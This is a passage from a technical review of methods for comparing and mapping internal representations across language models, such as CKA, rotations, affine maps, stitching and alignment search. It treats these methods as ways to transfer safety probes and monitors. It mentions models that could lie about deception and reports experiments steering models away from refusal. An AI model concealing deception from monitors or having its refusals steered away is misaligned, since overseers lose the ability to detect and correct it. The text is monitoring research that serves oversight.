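Lengths and angles may match even if coordinates do not, and researchers test this in several ways. Let X and Y hold the two models' activations on the same n anchor inputs, with one input per row and each column's mean subtracted.

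A *Procrustes fit* looks for the rotation that brings one set of activations closest to the other:

Q = argmin ‖XQ − Y‖ over all Q with QᵀQ = I,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The solution takes one step. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ. Because the fit produces a map, it can carry a steering vector or an SAE from one model to the other, and so it can support a claim of correspondence.

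*Linear CKA* (centered kernel alignment) gives a single score and no map:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) takes the inner products between one model's activations on every pair of inputs and compares this table with the same table for the other model. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional, and rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling either model's activations does not change it. The models may differ in width.

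*Relative representations* replace each activation with a list of its similarities to the anchor inputs. If a₁, …, aₖ are a model's activations on k anchors, the activation h becomes

(cos(h, a₁), …, cos(h, aₖ)).

Each text then gets a list of k numbers in every model, in the same order and whatever the model's width, so a probe trained on one model's lists can run on another's. Some cross-model deception probes work this way. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations leaves the lists unchanged, but a shear changes them, and so does a shift unless the researcher centres the activations first.

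All three comparisons depend on the anchor inputs. They also give the most weight to whatever varies most across those inputs, which is unlikely to be a safety-relevant concept if the inputs are ordinary text.

### One rotation between Pythia runs

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the boldest claim for rotations. McCann compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512 coordinates, trained separately from different random seeds, each with its own SAE. At the intermediate layers, decoder directions in one copy's SAE had close counterparts in another's, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. Researchers often take such numbers as evidence that models have learned the same features.

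McCann then ran one copy's SAE on another copy's activations. From the third layer onward, the reconstruction was worse than predicting the mean. After a single Procrustes rotation, fitted on one batch of text, the SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The fitted rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations. The nearest permutation was only about 7% closer to the fitted rotation than the identity was, which is consistent with Sweeney's failure to match coordinates across pretraining runs.

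The high cosines are hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann says that the decoder directions agree while the encoder reads from a rotated frame. But a rotation turns encoder rows and decoder directions alike, so if the frames really differ by a random rotation, the decoder directions should disagree just as much. With eight latents per coordinate, an SAE here would have 4,096 latents, and the best match for a randomly rotated direction would have a cosine of about 0.16. The paper does not explain how the directions can align anyway, or say how the SAEs were initialized. If they all started from the same random weights and their decoders moved little during training, the high cosines would reflect those shared initial weights rather than what the models had learned. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by initializing each SAE with different random weights.

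The recovered reconstruction is also weaker evidence than it looks. McCann ran the same experiment on a tiny transformer trained to track nested brackets, and added a control using random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance of the noise, compared with 97.6% to 99.0% for another run's rotated activations. A high score therefore mainly shows that the rotation has aligned the overall spread of the two sets of activations, not necessarily that it has mapped each text's activations to the right place.

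McCann's comparison of individual latents is more informative. It measures whether a latent fires on the same tokens when the SAE is given the other copy's activations. In Pythia, the average correlation was below 0.08 without the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of latents reached a correlation above 0.5. The rotation clearly recovers something the copies share, but roughly half the latents or more still respond quite differently, and a monitor that relied on a single latent could easily be using one of them.

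The paper also presents the rotation as a way to transfer steering vectors, but in its steering experiments McCann copied the vectors without rotating them. On Pythia, the copied vectors changed the receiving model's output 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's output. This shows that copying a vector directly is unsafe, but it doesn't show that rotating the vector would fix the problem.

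McCann worked alone, used models with at most 71 million parameters, and leaves large models to be tested. The copies also differed only in their random seed, while developers usually want to compare models that differ in more than that. Sweeney's rotation between two Qwen generations, which had different training data, reached an R² of only 0.15. R² is a stricter score because it measures how well each mapped activation predicts the other model's activation on the same text, so the two results may not conflict.

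### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when some are trained on images and others on text. Their evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rose with the models' size and ability. If the hypothesis held for the geometry of representations in general, we might expect safety-relevant concepts to converge too.

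Later tests narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models score higher by chance. Width raises the chance score because linear CKA between two sets of independent random vectors, with d coordinates on n inputs, is roughly d/(n + d) rather than zero. The tests used 1,024 captioned images, and the widest model had eight times as many coordinates as there were images, which would give about 0.89 for pure noise. Real activations vary along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still rises with width. Depth also raises the chance score because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

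Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption belonged to which image and recomputing the best score many times. They then set the zero point at the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. But one kind of measure kept its trend, with a correlation near 0.85. This was neighbour agreement:

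agreement = average over inputs i of |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k,

where N(i) and N′(i) are the k inputs closest to i in each model. With k = 10, chance agreement is only about 1% at any width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, accept the part about distances but dispute that the convergence is only local. They link all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network, called a minimum spanning tree, and count the links that the two models' trees share. This score also rises with capability, and across the 204 pairs its rank correlation with neighbour agreement is 0.968. The tree is partly local, though, so some of this correlation is built in. It always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour,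 and one link can do this for at most two inputs, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links join nearest neighbours.

Their result on distances is more convincing. You and colleagues kept the shared neighbours but gave less weight to those whose distances differed between the models. At a setting where a 10% difference in distance cuts a pair's weight to 0.39, neighbour agreement kept 39% of its value, and at a setting ten times stricter it kept 6%. They note that some loss is inevitable under such a rule, so it matters more that agreement also rose less steeply with capability as the rule got stricter.

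The surviving part of the hypothesis, neighbour agreement, could support a claim such as "both models place phishing emails near other scams". It does not provide a map or determine lengths or angles, so it gives no reason to expect one model's steering vector to work in another. Yao and colleagues add that the hypothesis never specifies which maps count as equivalences, and that any answer holds only for the kind of input tested. Here the inputs were captioned images, and every pair consisted of a vision model and a language model. Two chatbots trained on similar text might well agree more closely.

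### Shared geometry among language models

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared 23 base language models from six families, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters, using a version of CKA that corrects for the chance level. At matching depths, most pairs of models scored above 0.7, both for relations between words and for relations between different uses of one word. Scrambling the context lowered the scores considerably, so the agreement does not come only from which words the models read.

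Their more original experiment concerns how context moves a word's activation. They took about 1,000 words and placed each in a neutral prompt and in prompts that asked about, for example, the feelings it evokes. The difference between the two activations is the word's displacement φ. To predict the displacement of a new word w in model B, they averaged B's displacements for other words, using similarities measured in model A as weights:

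φ_B(w) ≈ Σ sⱼ φ_B(wⱼ) / Σ |sⱼ|,

where sⱼ is the cosine between the displacements of w and wⱼ in A. No fitted map enters the formula. The predictions were clearly better than those with shuffled weights, which stayed near zero. This is a stronger result than a similarity score, because it uses one model's geometry to predict something about words held out in another.

In the same data, the strongest direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance in the displacements, so a change of context does not move all words in the same direction. This is a reason for caution about steering with a single vector. The study used ordinary vocabulary in short prompts and did not test whether the models match on behaviours such as refusing a request or concealing a goal.

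### Why a high score can miss a rare feature

A score near 1 can coexist with complete disagreement about a rare concept. Suppose two models process 10,000 texts that vary along 100 directions, each with variance 1, and that the models agree on these perfectly. Ten of the texts are deceptive but otherwise typical. In model A, those ten also move 5 units along one further direction. Model B has no such direction. The variance along it in model A is about 0.001 × 25 = 0.025, which gives

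CKA = 100 / (√(100 + 0.025²) · √100) ≈ 0.999997.

The other measures barely change either. A rotation that matched the 100 common directions would account for 99.975% of model A's variance. Neighbour agreement with k = 10 would fall by about 0.002 at most, because only the ten texts and the few that have them as neighbours are affected. Yet a probe can identify the deceptive texts without error in model A, while no probe can do better than chance in model B.

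CKA is especially insensitive because it squares variances. The deception direction has 1/40 of the variance of an ordinary direction, so it gets 1/1,600 of the weight. If the anchor inputs include none of the ten texts, the deception direction has no variance in the data, and the data don't determine where a Procrustes fit rotates it.

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar concepts also appears in trained models. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 language models with 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. They fitted a rotation between pairs of models on 3,000 common English words, then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as whether "wedding dress" lay closer to red or to white. In all 32 comparisons, the positions of these concepts differed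 more between bilingual and English-only models than between English-only models with different seeds.

Some of the estimates for single languages are uncertain because each bilingual condition had only one seed, and Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether the differences affect what the models write. But they fitted the map on one set of texts, tested it on the concept of interest, and compared the results with ordinary variation between seeds, which is the right design for a safety claim. Their measures disagreed with one another. Positions along the contrasts differed by 0.386 more than between seeds, while disagreement over nearest neighbours rose by only 0.015, so a researcher who checked only the neighbours would have found almost no difference. Replacing the rotation with a more flexible affine map increased the difference in positions to 0.580, perhaps because an affine map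 can also stretch the directions along which they measured it.

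## Affine maps: matching what can be read out linearly

When Sweeney compared two generations of Qwen, a rotation predicted 15% of the variance in held-out activations and a linear map predicted 47%. Linear and affine maps also have theoretical support. A language model computes its output scores with a linear step, and if two models always produce the same scores, their activations just before that step can differ only by such a map. But most safety work uses activations from middle layers, where this theorem doesn't apply and the support for affine maps is experimental.

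### Equal outputs and the last layer

At the end of a language model, the final activation h(x) for a text x, taken after the last normalization step, gives each token i in the vocabulary a score:

sᵢ(x) = uᵢ·h(x).

The vector uᵢ is the token's readout vector. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor consider a second model of the same width d, with activations h′(x) and readout vectors u′ᵢ. They assume that:

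- both models give every token the same score on every text;
- each model's readout vectors span all d dimensions;
- the first model's activations span all d dimensions.

They prove, using only basic linear algebra, that exactly one matrix A satisfies h′(x) = Ah(x) for every text x, and that A is invertible.

1. Pick d tokens whose readout vectors in the first model are linearly independent, and stack those vectors as the rows of a square matrix U. Stack the same tokens' vectors from the second model as U′.
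2. U′ is invertible, as U is. If some combination Σ aᵢu′ᵢ were zero, equal scores would give (Σ aᵢuᵢ)·h(x) = 0 for every text. The activations span the space, so Σ aᵢuᵢ would have to be zero, and then every aᵢ is zero.
3. Equal scores on the d tokens mean U′h′(x) = Uh(x), so h′(x) = (U′)⁻¹U h(x). The matrix A = (U′)⁻¹U is invertible and is the same for every text.
4. If another matrix B also worked, (A − B)h(x) would be zero for every text, and since the activations span the space, B = A.

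The readout vectors transform like probes, u′ᵢ = (A⁻¹)ᵀuᵢ, because a readout vector is a probe for the next token.

Two refinements bring the theorem closer to real models. Probabilities determine a text's scores only up to a constant added to all of them, so Lee and Kondor subtract the score of one reference token and require the differences between readout vectors to span the space. Some models also add a bias βᵢ to each score. Appending βᵢ to the readout vector and a 1 to the activation includes the bias in the dot product, since uᵢ·h + βᵢ = (uᵢ, βᵢ)·(h, 1). The theorem then gives a linear map from (h, 1) to (h′, 1). Because the last entry must stay 1, the map on the original activations has the affine form h′ = Ah + t.

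The conditions on span are fairly mild. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a width of at most 1,600, so its readout vectors very probably span the space. But no two separately trained models meet the condition of identical scores.

The proof's third step fails for middle layers because it relies on scores being a linear function of activations, and many nonlinear operations separate a middle layer from the output. For example, if one network held a number z at some layer, and another held z³ and took the cube root in its next layer, both would give the same outputs, but no affine map would relate z and z³. A transformer can't make every such change, but nobody has shown that it can make only affine ones. Lee and Kondor suggest that middle layers may obey richer or only approximate symmetries.

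### Directions that the output ignores

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require the widths to match or the vectors to span the space, though it still assumes a common vocabulary. It projects each model's activations onto the part that affects the differences between token scores. Two models then have the same next-token probabilities exactly when invertible linear maps connect these parts of their activations, and the corresponding parts of their readout vectors, in a way that preserves the products between the two. Equal probabilities don't constrain the rest of the activations.

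Suppose a model of width 3 has activations (a, b, a²), and all its readout vectors have 0 as their third coordinate. A model of width 2 with activations (a, b) can have exactly the same outputs. A linear probe can detect whether a² exceeds 1 in the wider model, because the third coordinate is a². No linear probe can detect this in the narrower model if a takes both large positive and large negative values. So identical outputs don't guarantee that the same concepts are linearly readable in both models.

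Marconato and colleagues ask which linear properties must hold in all models with the same outputs if they hold in one. One such property is that a model linearly represents a question about a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" This means that an affine function of the activation for the text alone gives the output-relevant part of the activation for the text with the question added. A linear probe on the activation for the text alone can then predict the model's answer. Marconato and colleagues prove that if this property depends only on the output-relevant parts of the activations, either all models with the same next-token probabilities have it or none do.

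For a question such as "Is this request harmful?", the result applies to a probe for the model's answer, and that answer may be wrong. The answer to "Are you lying?" is of little use, since a deceptive model could answer no. The linear map between the output-relevant parts is more useful here because it carries over any probe that reads only those parts, whether or not the model would report the property truthfully.

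Other familiar patterns have no such guarantee. For example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often nearly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Equal outputs guarantee this pattern only in the part of the space that affects the outputs, yet researchers regularly see it in plots of the whole space. Marconato and colleagues infer that something else, perhaps the training algorithm, also narrows the range of models that people obtain.

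### The probe-visible quotient

A developer who wants to move a set of monitors between models doesn't need the complete activations to match. Stack the weight vectors of k linear probes as the rows of a matrix W. A direction v is invisible to the whole set if

Wv = 0,

because adding v to an activation changes no score. The *probe-visible quotient* treats two activations as the same if they differ only by an invisible direction. With 11 linearly independent probes at width 4,096, the quotient has 11 dimensions and ignores the other 4,085.

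Lee and Kondor prove that if two models' sets of linear probes can produce the same scores on every text, a single linear isomorphism matches their quotients. The theorem holds at any layer and width, even if the models' outputs differ. But it assumes that the probes already match on the concepts, which is usually what a researcher wants to find out. It shows what has to be aligned if they do match.

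In a synthetic test, Lee and Kondor embedded the same eight-dimensional concept space in two sets of activations, one with 64 dimensions and one with 128, and added as many as 56 dimensions of irrelevant variation. They trained five probes on the first set and fitted a map on 5,000 unlabelled pairs. Concepts within the span of the five probes transferred through the quotient with a balanced accuracy of 0.991, while a concept outside the span scored 0.519, close to guessing. A map fitted to the full activations transferred that concept too, with an accuracy of 0.989.

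Lee and Kondor count the quotient's failure as an advantage because it shows a developer that the original probes don't cover the concept. That is reasonable for deciding which monitors to trust, and they apply the same method to safety monitors. But the failure is not evidence that the second model lacked the concept, since both sets of activations in this experiment contained it by construction. The method also becomes unstable when the probes are nearly duplicates. One dimension of the quotient then depends on tiny differences between scores, and small errors in those differences become large errors in the map.

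Invertible affine maps also preserve what some nonlinear probes can detect. If a quadratic probe detects a property in one model, a suitably transformed quadratic probe gives the same scores after the map. This matters when a property depends on a combination of two others. For example, Lee and Kondor define a policy mismatch as answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. A linear classifier given scores for the prompt's risk and the response's refusal detected mismatches with an AUROC of 0.906, and a quadratic one reached 0.974. But a probe restricted to a short list of coordinates or products of coordinates can fail after an affine map, because the map can spread each coordinate over many others.

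### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Since real models' outputs are never identical, the theorem matters in practice only if something like it holds for outputs that are close. Whether it does depends on what "close" means. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the following quantity over texts:

KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p′ᵢ),

where pᵢ and p′ᵢ are the two models' probabilities for token i. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two models can have a KL divergence as small as anyone likes while no linear map relates their activations.

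The construction starts with a model whose readout vectors all have length ρ and point in different directions. Each text's activation lies closest to the readout vector of its most likely token. The second model assigns the same readout vectors to different tokens, and each token's cluster of activations moves with its vector. Both models therefore favour the same token for every text, but they disagree about which tokens come second and third because the clusters have different neighbours. As ρ grows, the favoured token gets nearly all the probability, so the disagreement hardly affects the KL divergence, but the activations don't change.

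To measure the mismatch, Nielsen and colleagues use canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It looks for a weighted sum of one model's coordinates and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible:

r₁ = max over a and b of corr(a·h, b·h′).

It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Invertible affine maps leave the average unchanged, and it equals 1 when such a map connects the two models' activations exactly. In a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 at ρ = 3 to 0.0001 at ρ = 18, while the average correlation rose only from 0.0006 to 0.001.

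This seems to contradict Lee and Kondor, who also prove an approximate version of their theorem. If the squared difference between the two models' scores, summed over tokens and averaged over texts, is at most ε², then some linear map A satisfies

average of ‖h′(x) − Ah(x)‖² ≤ ε²/σ²,

where σ is the smallest singular value of the second model's readout matrix, a measure of how weakly the scores respond to the activation direction that affects them least.

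The two results are compatible because they use different measures of closeness. Suppose both models give the correct token a score of 20. The first gives "ship" 5 and "horse" 0, and the second gives "ship" 0 and "horse" 5. The KL divergence is only about 0.0000015, because both alternatives are so improbable, but the squared score difference is 50. In the construction with growing ρ, the score differences and σ both grow in proportion to ρ. The bound ε²/σ² therefore never shrinks, and the approximate theorem gives no guarantee about these models.

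*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that if no token's probability falls below a floor τ, the squared distance between scores is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. For a language model, a small KL divergence is therefore almost no guarantee of similar activations.

The gap matters for safety because harmful continuations are improbable after most texts. Two chatbots could have a tiny KL divergence on ordinary conversations and still differ greatly in how they score the tokens that would begin a dangerous answer. A developer who matches the distributions on ordinary text therefore has little evidence about whether the models represent the danger alike.

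It is less clear how often training produces such pairs. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final activations on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. Two of the networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but an average canonical correlation of only 0.55. In one, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other between cars and horses. However, the KL divergence between these networks was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly equal, and the result shows only that equally good models can have different representations. In separate experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations, which is a reason to hope that the representations of large language models differ less than the theorem allows.

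### Stitching two language models together

*Model stitching* tests a map by using it to feed one model's activations into another model's later layers. If the resulting predictions are still good, the map has preserved much of what those layers need.

Chen and colleagues fitted their affine maps by matching activations on 180,000 samples of web text and tested them on another 1,000. To choose the layer of the larger model, they used a variant of CCA that first discards low-variance directions. The table shows the next-token losses, and each increase is relative to the loss of the model that finishes the prediction.

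| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8%) |

Chen and colleagues take the results to support a weak form of universality, in which models of different sizes share many features. That seems fair, since an unrelated activation would ruin the prediction. But every stitched model had a higher loss than the smaller of the two models alone, although the difference was only 0.01 when GPT-2 small fed into GPT-2 medium. The worst-case rise of 0.92 means that the stitched Gemma model typically gave the correct token about 40% as much probability as the 9B model did. These increases are much larger than those from mapping activations into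 the other space and back. A round trip is an easier test, because the return map can undo the outward one even if the second model could not use the result.

The transferred SAEs were also worse than native ones. The original Gemma SAE left 21% of the variance in the smaller model's activations unexplained, and its transferred version left 42% in the larger model's. For the GPT-2 pair, the figures were 11% and 39%. Starting from a transferred SAE still cut the computation needed to train a new one on the larger Pythia model by 30% to 50%.

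Some features transferred better than others. In an experiment with GPT-2, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. They called an SAE latent structural if it fired on all versions of a sentence and semantic otherwise. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. A latent for deception or bioweapons would presumably count as semantic, so a map's good average score is weak evidence that it transfers that latent well.

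Their steering experiments show the same unevenness. They computed vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in a given European language and moved them between the 2B and 9B models. The table gives the percentage of responses in the target language for five of the 20 languages. Without steering, none of the five exceeded 1%.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
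|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

German transferred almost perfectly, while Czech barely transferred at all. The native vectors are an imperfect standard, since the 9B model's own French vector mostly failed but the one from the smaller model worked. Languages that were more common in the web text used to fit the maps tended to transfer better. One likely explanation is that the fit is more accurate on common content. Dangerous requests are also rare in web text, so a map fitted to such text may transfer a refusal vector poorly.

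Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than vectors for languages. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they took the formatting vectors from the last token of a chat prompt, near special formatting tokens that never occur in the web text. Researchers often take refusal vectors from the same position.

### The Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose more generally, in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map can approximately convert the activations at a layer of one into those at a layer of the other. They explain this by supposing that every model's activations are a projection of one universal set of features. If both models activate the same features with the same strengths, an affine map can then recover the universal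 features from one model and project them into the other.

The recovery step is doubtful if the first model is small, because a projection to fewer dimensions loses information that no linear map can restore. The derivation is exact only if the larger model uses none of the lost information.

Bello and colleagues support the idea with a fit between two SAE dictionaries, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Gemma 2 9B. They looked for a linear map from the larger model's 16,384 decoder directions to the smaller model's, pairing them by index, and report a total error of about 114. Random matrices gave much larger errors. But separately trained SAEs have no reason to list their features in the same order, and a calculation suggests that the fit found nothing. If the decoder directions have length 1, as is usual, the smaller model's dictionary has a total size of √16,384 = 128. Fitting it with 3,584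 unrelated predictors would leave an error of

128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) ≈ 113.

The reported error is what unrelated dictionaries would give. The random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger. Shuffling the order of one dictionary would have been a better baseline.

The steering tests are more informative. Bello and colleagues computed a refusal vector from 128 ordinary instructions and 128 harmful ones, and fitted the map between the 2B and 9B chat models on other text. They then steered each model away from refusal and used GPT-4.1 to rate whether its responses to harmful requests were harmless. They compared the mapped vector with no steering and with the receiving model's own vector. The mapped vector worked as well as the model's own, whether it was mapped from 2B to 9B or from 9B to 2B. With only 15 responses at each steering strength, the standard error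 can be as high as 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, so moderate differences would be hard to detect.

They also steered the 9B base model on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions, about topics such as narcissism and whether the model believes humans are watching it. For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred one answer when steered with its own vector and when steered with the vector from the 2B model. Average correlations between the two measurements ranged from 0.73 to 0.98.

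These correlations are hard to interpret because the same 9B model answered the same questions both times. Even a vector that did nothing might produce a strong correlation, because the model's original preferences might be close to its preferences under mild steering. Bello and colleagues did not test a random vector of the same length, which would have shown how much of the correlation comes from the questions themselves. Their formula for the mapped vector, Av + t, also includes the map's constant shift, t, which should have cancelled and which Chen and colleagues left out. The shift adds the same vector to every concept's direction, and some of the measured effect could come from that.

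### An exact map to noise

The perfect linear match that a researcher normally finds with 1,000 texts at width 4,096 doesn't even require a second model, because random noise will do as the target. Let the columns of H be the 1,000 activations, and suppose that they are linearly independent. Let the columns of R be any 1,000 target vectors. Then

A = R(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ gives AH = R(HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀH = R.

A three-dimensional example shows why. Suppose two texts have activations (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). A matrix sends these to its first and second columns, so the researcher can get a perfect fit by copying the two targets into those columns. A third text with activation (0,0,1) goes to the third column, which the data do not constrain. At width 4,096, the data leave 3,096 dimensions undetermined.

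Using somewhat more texts than dimensions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When the targets are noise, a map fitted on n texts still explains about d/(n − 1) of the targets' variance on those texts. For width d = 4,096, this is 50% with 8,192 texts and 4% with 100,000. CCA has the same weakness. With 6,000 texts, more than half of the 4,096 canonical correlations between two sets of noise are exactly 1.

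A claim that an affine map reveals shared structure therefore needs several controls:

- *More samples than dimensions*, preferably many times more. Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so 100,000 tokens from 1,000 texts are worth less than 100,000 tokens from separate texts.
- *Held-out inputs*. The researcher should score the map on whole texts that had no part in the fit, including enough texts that involve the concept in question.
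- *Shuffled pairs*. Pairing each activation from one model with the activation for a different text in the other, then refitting, shows how high the score goes when the map can't use what the texts have in common.
- *An untrained model*. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) recommends stitching from a randomly initialized network to measure how much the map has learned by itself.

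A stitch trained to do well on a task, rather than to match activations, may solve part of the task itself, in which case good performance is weak evidence of what the networks share. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes stitched image classifiers that exploit clues neither original network had used, and tests for this by planting pixel patterns that give away the class.

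### Angles and intervention sizes

Affine maps can change angles, so the deception and refusal directions may be orthogonal in one model but not in the other, even when the match between the models passes every control. A researcher who wants to claim that they are orthogonal in both models has to measure the angle in each.

The match also doesn't mean that pushing both models' activations by the same distance will make both refuse. Chen and colleagues rescaled each transferred vector and reset its strength using the receiving model's activations, while Bello and colleagues tried a range of strengths.

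Measuring the push by its effect on the output avoids the difficulty. In the last layer, adding v changes token i's score by uᵢ·v. In a second model with the same scores, adding Av changes it by the same amount. So a claim that a push raises the score of "Sorry" by 3 can hold exactly in both models, even if v and Av have very different lengths.

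## Nonlinear maps and intervention tests that are too easy to pass

A nonlinear map can match concepts that no affine map can, but it can also fit almost any set of activations to almost any other. Researchers therefore often test such maps by using them to copy one piece of information from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. A flexible enough map can pass this test whatever the model computes, and sometimes a linear map can too.

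### Swapping part of an activation

An *interchange intervention* tests whether a network uses a particular variable to compute its answer. The researcher writes a simple algorithm that contains the variable, then runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. Partway through the base run, the researcher replaces the part of the activation thought to hold the variable with the same part from the source run. The network's output should then match what the algorithm gives when the variable has its source value and everything else comes from the base.

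Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that answers whether p and q are both true:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, answer "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8.

Suppose the variable is p, with p = 0 and q = 1 in the base and p = 1 and q = 1 in the source. The algorithm outputs "true", since p now comes from the source. But copying h₁ from the source gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false". The network encodes p and q separately, but rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher undoes the rotation, copies the first coordinate and restores the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true".

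*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the rotation from examples. Each swap computes

h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source],

where R is the rotation and D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that selects the coordinates to copy. Gradient descent adjusts R, with the network's weights frozen, so that the outputs agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The share of swaps that agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

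Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a small network that receives two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. DAS found where the first layer separately represents whether each pair matches, with an accuracy of up to 1.00, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached 0.60. Accuracy stayed near chance (0.50) for the rival hypothesis that the network stores the first object's identity and does all the comparing at the end.

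A perfect score can still be misleading about what the copied part represents. In a second experiment, the language model BERT classified whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. DAS found a perfect match for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a further rotation split the subspace DAS found into parts that held the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98, so the subspace held the words rather than the relation between them.

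Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on random networks that performed at chance on the equality task. Intervention accuracy stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small, but rose when it was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. They take this as evidence that DAS can't create new behaviour from nothing, but it also means that even a rotation can exploit accidental structure in a wide enough network.

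### Swaps between two models

In Model Alignment Search, Grant's method for comparing networks, the base comes from one model and the source from another:

h_new = Q₁⁻¹[(I − D)Q₁h₁ + D Q₂h₂].

Q₁ and Q₂ are the two models' rotations, each with an overall scale. If the widths differ, zero padding or trimming makes the copied part fit. Training also includes swaps within each model, which push the copied part to exclude activity that has no effect on behaviour. Grant reports the accuracy of the worst direction.

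Grant tested Model Alignment Search on small recurrent networks that receive some number of tokens and must then output the same number. Model stitching between two such networks was almost perfect even when the map passed only two dimensions, whereas Model Alignment Search needed about four. Stitching is easier because it replaces the whole activation, so the map only has to produce one workable activation for each answer and doesn't have to capture how the receiving model's activations normally vary.

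The method can also show that networks each have a variable for the same quantity but encode it differently. Grant trained other networks to reply with the count rounded to a multiple of three, or with its remainder after division by four. DAS found a number variable in each kind of network, but swapping that variable between networks trained on different tasks worked less well than swapping it within a single network.

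Low accuracy after a swap doesn't always mean that a concept is missing. Swapping hidden states between the recurrent networks and transformers worked poorly, even though CKA suggested they were more similar. Grant attributes this to the transformers recomputing the count from earlier tokens at each step. They can count, but they don't store a running total where the swap occurs.

Grant's safety example uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fine-tuned on either toxic or nontoxic text. Swaps between two toxic models were more accurate than swaps between a toxic and a nontoxic one, while pairs of nontoxic models showed no significant advantage. This is weak evidence of a shared toxicity feature. The training objective was to reproduce the source model's tokens, with no separate variable for toxicity, so the toxic models may have scored higher only because they write alike.

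### Any network, any algorithm

DAS and Model Alignment Search, as these experiments used them, allow little beyond rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any invertible map φ may take the rotation's place. They prove that for any network and any algorithm, some φ makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts, provided that:

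- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs have different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, for each possible answer, some activation makes the network give that answer without a tie;
- the network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate per layer to spare;
- the network already answers ordinary inputs as the algorithm does.

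These conditions are mild. For the second, Sutter and colleagues prove that it almost surely holds in transformers with random real-valued weights.

A simplified version of the proof, for a layer with two coordinates, shows how φ cheats.

1. Number the texts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let φ send the activation for text n to (n, n). Either coordinate alone now identifies the text, and therefore the value of any variable in the algorithm.
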